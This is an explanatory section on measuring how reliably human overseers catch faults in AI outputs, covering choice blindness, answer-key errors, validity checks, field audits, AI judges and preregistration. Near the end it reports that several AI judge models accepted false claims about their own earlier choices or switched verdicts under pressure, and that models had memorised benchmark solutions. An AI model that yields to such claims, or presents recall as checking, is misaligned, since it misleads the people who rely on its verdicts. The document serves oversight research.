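People can also lose track of their own judgements. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

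Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI outputs. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each picked the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. They then had to justify ten of their choices on a separate page. For four of the ten, the page showed the response they had rejected, presented as the one they had selected.

The 50 people noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of them missed all four swaps they were shown. One person had picked a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the person praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

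The 95% interval for the share of missed swaps runs from 86.2% to 94.2%. It is probably a little too narrow, because some people were more alert than others. If everyone had been equally likely to notice a swap, about 34 people would have missed all four.

Wu's study doesn't measure how stable people's preferences are, because it didn't ask anyone to choose again. In 69 cases (34.5%), people didn't object to the swap, but their reasons matched the response they had originally chosen, so they may well have chosen it again. In 42 cases (21%), their reasons matched the swapped response, and in 71 (35.5%) their reasons were too vague to match either. The study also tested preferences instead of the ability to find errors, hid the other response while people wrote their reasons, and relied mainly on AI models to classify those reasons.

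Testers should ask overseers to mark the fault and explain it while giving the verdict, with the output still on the screen. A reason collected later may describe whatever the tester shows the overseer then, and a vague reason such as "good response" would fit almost any output.

### Errors in the answer key

If 5% of the verdicts in an answer key are wrong, a perfect overseer will disagree with all of them and score 95%. An imperfect overseer could score too low or too high. With two possible verdicts, the score is:

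score = a − e + 2b

Here a is the overseer's true accuracy, e is the share of outputs where the key is wrong, and b is the share where both the key and the overseer are wrong. Suppose that, of 1,000 outputs, the overseer judges 800 correctly and the key is wrong on 50.

| Key errors that the overseer shares | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 10, the number expected if their errors are unrelated | 77% |
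| All 50 | 85% |

The last row is plausible if the experts who wrote the key and the overseer both fell for the same convincing errors.

When faults are rare, a few errors in the answer key can badly distort the measured catch rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the key misses five of these and wrongly marks 19 sound outputs as faulty. The key is 97.6% accurate. But it lists 64 outputs as faulty, and a perfect overseer would reject only 45 of them, so their measured catch rate would be 70%.

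Answer keys written by experts can contain more mistakes than the experts expect. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

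If 42% of the problems had been faulty in 2024, the second reviewers would have caught only about one faulty problem in eight. We can't be sure they did so badly, because the set of problems changed between the two reviews and errors may have been counted differently in each. But a second expert review that finds few errors is not enough to show that an answer key is sound.

Coding tests have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which software tests decide whether a solution is correct. To build it, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks and removed the flawed ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws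 in 59.4% of the 138.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the flaw rate for the whole set. The audit still shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed. In one, the tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. An overseer who accepted a correct solution that used another name would appear to have missed a fault.

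OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The news site NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as well.

Errors in the answer key may affect comparisons less than they affect absolute scores. According to the news aggregator backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised AI models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar. With a faulty key, a comparison of two groups of overseers could likewise be reliable, as long as neither group shares more of the key's errors than the other, but a claim that overseers miss at most 5% of faults could not.

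Testers often recheck the answer key only where an overseer disagrees with it, which can only raise the overseer's score. Suppose an overseer disagrees with the key on 40 of 300 outputs, and a new panel finds that the key was wrong on 12 of them. Correcting those 12 raises the score from 86.7% to 90.7%. The panel then checks a random 60 of the 260 outputs where the overseer agreed with the key, and finds that both were wrong on three. This suggests about 13 shared errors among the 260, which would lower the score to about 86.3%, though a sample of 60 gives only a rough estimate. The panel should review both kinds of output mixed together, without seeing the key's or the overseer's verdicts.

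### Ruling out other explanations for a good score

Even with a perfect answer key, an overseer can give the right verdict without checking anything. They may already know the answer, guess, follow an AI assistant, or notice that a planted error is written in a different style. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Overseers' prior knowledge may explain part of the gain in the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. To help identify such knowledge, the tester can ask overseers to answer each question before they see the model's output, and let them say "I don't know". The tester then reports a separate catch rate for outputs where the overseer did not first answer correctly. Answering first might make people read more critically, so the tester should ask only a random half of the overseers to do it and compare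 the two groups' catch rates.

A tester can also use questions that are beyond the overseers' knowledge. It is better to choose these by testing a separate group of people from the same pool as the overseers and confirming that this group does no better than chance. If the tester instead picks the questions that each overseer got wrong at first, scores can improve without any checking. Somebody who guesses again on a two-option question will be right half the time, so their score on those questions would rise from 0% to 50%.

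Guessing is a bigger problem for tests of checking than for many tests of AI models. Besiroglu and colleagues required each FrontierMath problem to have less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly, but an overseer who tosses a coin will catch half of all faulty outputs. If the overseer also has to identify the faulty page of a 20-page report, tossing a coin and picking a page at random will succeed only 2.5% of the time.

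If overseers must give a reason for each rejection, the tester gets two catch rates. Suppose an overseer rejects 40 of 60 faulty reports and correctly explains the fault in 27 of those 40. The overseer noticed between 45% and 67% of the faults. The lower figure may be too low, because some people see that a step is wrong but can't explain why. Even the skilled programmers who annotated *FindTheFlaws* often gave explanations that didn't match the reference.

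To test whether planted faults have telltale signs, the tester can show some people the outputs without the sources, tools or task description needed to check them. If these people still reject 40% of the faulty outputs and only 15% of the sound ones, something about the wording reveals the faults.

If overseers have an AI assistant, the test should include outputs on which the assistant is wrong. An overseer who catches 90% of the faults the assistant points out and 5% of the rest is mostly passing on the assistant's verdicts. The overseer and assistant's combined score may still be useful to an organisation that always provides the same assistant, but it doesn't show that the person can check outputs themselves.

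### From the test to ordinary work

A score may not hold even for new outputs of the same kind if the tester adjusted anything after seeing the results. *READY or Not*, from Scale AI, gives a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use with a given amount of human review. The tester uses one set of cases to choose which outputs people will review, then freezes that choice and evaluates it on cases nobody has used before. The choice passes only if the lower end of the score's margin of error clears the target. If it fails, the tester can't adjust it and try again on the same cases.

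The procedure also shows what an organisation has to assume about its reviewers. Let c be the share of outputs that nobody reviews, a the share of these that are right, and h the share of reviewed outputs that end up right. Then:

overall reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose an organisation reviews only 30% of an agent's outputs, and 80% of the unreviewed ones are right. For 83% of all outputs to be right, reviewers have to get at least 90% of theirs right. The organisation may have measured its reviewers at 92% on randomly chosen outputs, but it will probably send them the ones the agent is least sure about. *READY or Not* warns that these may be harder than average and that an organisation must say openly if it has assumed the reviewers' accuracy, h, instead of measuring it.

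Other differences between the test and the job call for the same caution. Reviewers' scores on planted errors should be compared with their scores on natural errors from the same model. Before a score on code is used to approve a reviewer for database queries, there should be at least a small test on queries. Even if the reviewers who do best on code also do best on queries, all of the reviewers may do much worse on queries than on code.

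In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests of compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer has been trained and can stop the system, but needs an experiment to measure how many faults the reviewer catches. Such experiments take considerable expertise to run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* adds that standard evaluation methods may be inadequate because oversight depends on the workplace as well as the person.

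An organisation can measure how well reviewers perform on ordinary working days by slipping outputs with known answers into the normal queue. If a reviewer handles 100 outputs a day and two have known faults, the organisation will have about 500 verdicts on faulty outputs after 250 working days.

The method has several limits:

- Reviewers may learn to recognise the inserted outputs, so they have to look like the others and arrive at unpredictable times.
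- If 2% of ordinary outputs are faulty, adding two known faults to every 100 roughly doubles the share, which may make people more willing to reject.
- Staff who know about the practice may work more carefully, and keeping it secret could damage their trust in their employer.
- The organisation must remove every inserted fault before it takes effect, including the ones that reviewers accept.

An organisation can instead have experts re-examine a random sample of past outputs. This measures naturally occurring errors without interfering with the reviewers' work. Auditing only the accepted outputs shows how many errors the reviewers missed, but calculating a catch rate also requires auditing some of the rejected outputs.

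Suppose reviewers accepted 9,400 outputs last year and rejected 600. Experts check a sample of each and find faults in six of 300 accepted outputs (2%) and 60 of 150 rejected ones (40%). Applied to the whole year, those rates suggest that reviewers missed 188 faulty outputs and caught 240, a catch rate of 56%. But because the experts found only six faulty outputs among the accepted ones, the true share of faults there could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, which would put the catch rate between about 37% and 77%.

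The experts will also miss some faults, especially those that are hard for anyone to find. They should have more time than the reviewers and not know the original verdict. A second audit a year later may find faults that nobody could have seen at first, but the reviewers will be working with a newer model by then, so it will be more useful for checking the first audit than for assessing them.

### When an AI judge can replace a person

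Human verdicts are expensive, so testers may want to use AI judges. Using them to help write the answer key requires different evidence from using them to take the test in place of human overseers.

For writing keys, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a statistical test of whether an AI judge can replace one member of a human panel:

1. At least three people label each output in a sample. About 100 outputs are often enough.
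2. A program draws outputs at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, picks three of the human labels for each, and calculates how well they agree.
3. It replaces one of the three labels with the AI judge's and recalculates the agreement.
4. It repeats this many times. The judge passes if agreement stays within a small margin of the original in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The default margin is a tenth of the disagreement among people. Omar and colleagues measure agreement on a scale like kappa's, where 1 is perfect. If people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so replacing one of them with the AI may lower agreement by at most 0.04. They recommend the test only where people agree at 0.2 or more, because below that people share little common judgement for the AI to match. An earlier version of the test, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart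 and Dror, 2025), required the same people to label every item, which is rarely practical in large projects.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five ways of prompting each model, the number rose to 95 (47%), though some of the rise may be luck, because each model had several chances to pass. The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that has passed on one kind of output needs to be tested again on the next.

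Passing shows only that the AI judge agrees with people, who may be wrong. If three doctors all believe the same outdated advice, the judge will pass by repeating it and may fail by giving the current advice. A tester who wants to use the judge to help write an answer key should therefore also compare its labels with a sample of carefully audited answers.

Using an AI judge in place of the human overseer requires further checks. On a sample of the same outputs, the judge should have about the same catch rate and false-alarm rate as people and miss mostly the same faults. If the test compares two procedures, switching from one to the other should also affect the judge and people in the same way. In Carro and colleagues' study, however, the debates that helped people made some AI judges less accurate.

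AI judges may also have memorized the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A judge whose training data included a public test may score well on it without checking anything.

AI judges can also be easily swayed. Wu had 15 models choose between two responses and then told them, falsely, that they had chosen the other one. Nine models nearly always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim 4% to 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasons were still in the conversation and 51.7% of the time when it had given only its choice. When Wu instead told the models that the other response was much better, they typically switched about 91% of the time. A tester should therefore collect each AI verdict in a fresh session and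 give no hint of the expected answer.

AI judges are useful for trying out a test, for example to find outputs that are far too easy to check, but a claim about how well people check outputs has to be based on data from people.

### Fixing the plan in advance

A tester makes many small decisions that affect the result. Suppose overseers need a catch rate of at least 80% to pass. The tester has to decide whether a rejection for the wrong reason counts as a catch, whether to exclude people who finished suspiciously fast, and whether to keep outputs on which the experts disagreed. Each decision could reasonably go either way, so there are eight possible analyses. If these give catch rates from 74% to 83%, a tester who has already seen the results can choose whether the overseers pass.

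Preregistration prevents this. The tester writes down the plan before collecting any verdicts and deposits a dated copy where nobody can change it. If publishing the plan would reveal the test, the tester can keep it sealed until the study ends. The plan should contain the exact claim, the categories, the number of outputs and overseers, the rules for excluding data, the analysis, and how the tester will audit the key. It should also say when data collection stops, because a tester who checks the results every week and stops at the first good one is more likely to get a good result by chance.

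The plan has to list the categories because redrawing them later can hide a weakness as well as create a false strength. Suppose overseers catch 72 of 80 faults in sales contracts (90%) and 10 of 20 in leases (50%). Merging the two into "contracts" gives a catch rate of 82%, and the overseers pass for both. If the tester had listed leases separately in advance, the overseers would have failed for leases.

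A tester can still change the plan if something goes wrong, or look for patterns nobody expected. The report should then include the planned result and label the rest as exploratory. An unexpected pattern is good evidence only if it appears again in new data.

### A checklist of evidence and claims

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Overseers get similar scores when they judge the same outputs again | The score is repeatable |
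| Overseers agree with one another | They apply similar standards |
| Independent experts audit the key, including outputs on which the key and the overseers agree | The scores are accurate to within the estimated error of the key |
| Overseers had no right answer beforehand, and locate and explain the faults | They found the faults by checking |
| People without the means to check do no better than chance | The wording does not give the faults away |
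| Overseers meet the limit on new outputs, with nothing adjusted afterwards | They meet it for that model and category |
| Catch rates are similar for planted and natural errors | The result applies to errors the model makes unprompted |
| Reviewers catch known faults placed in their normal queue | They catch faults of that kind on ordinary working days |
| Experts audit both accepted and rejected outputs | The estimated catch rate applies to ordinary work, apart from faults the experts also miss |
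| An AI judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another | It can replace one member of the panel for that task, provided the panel itself is reliable |
| An AI judge has the same error rates as people, misses the same faults and responds to changes in the same way | It can stand in for people when trying out that test |
| The tester recorded the claim, categories and analysis before collecting data | The tester did not choose them to fit the results |
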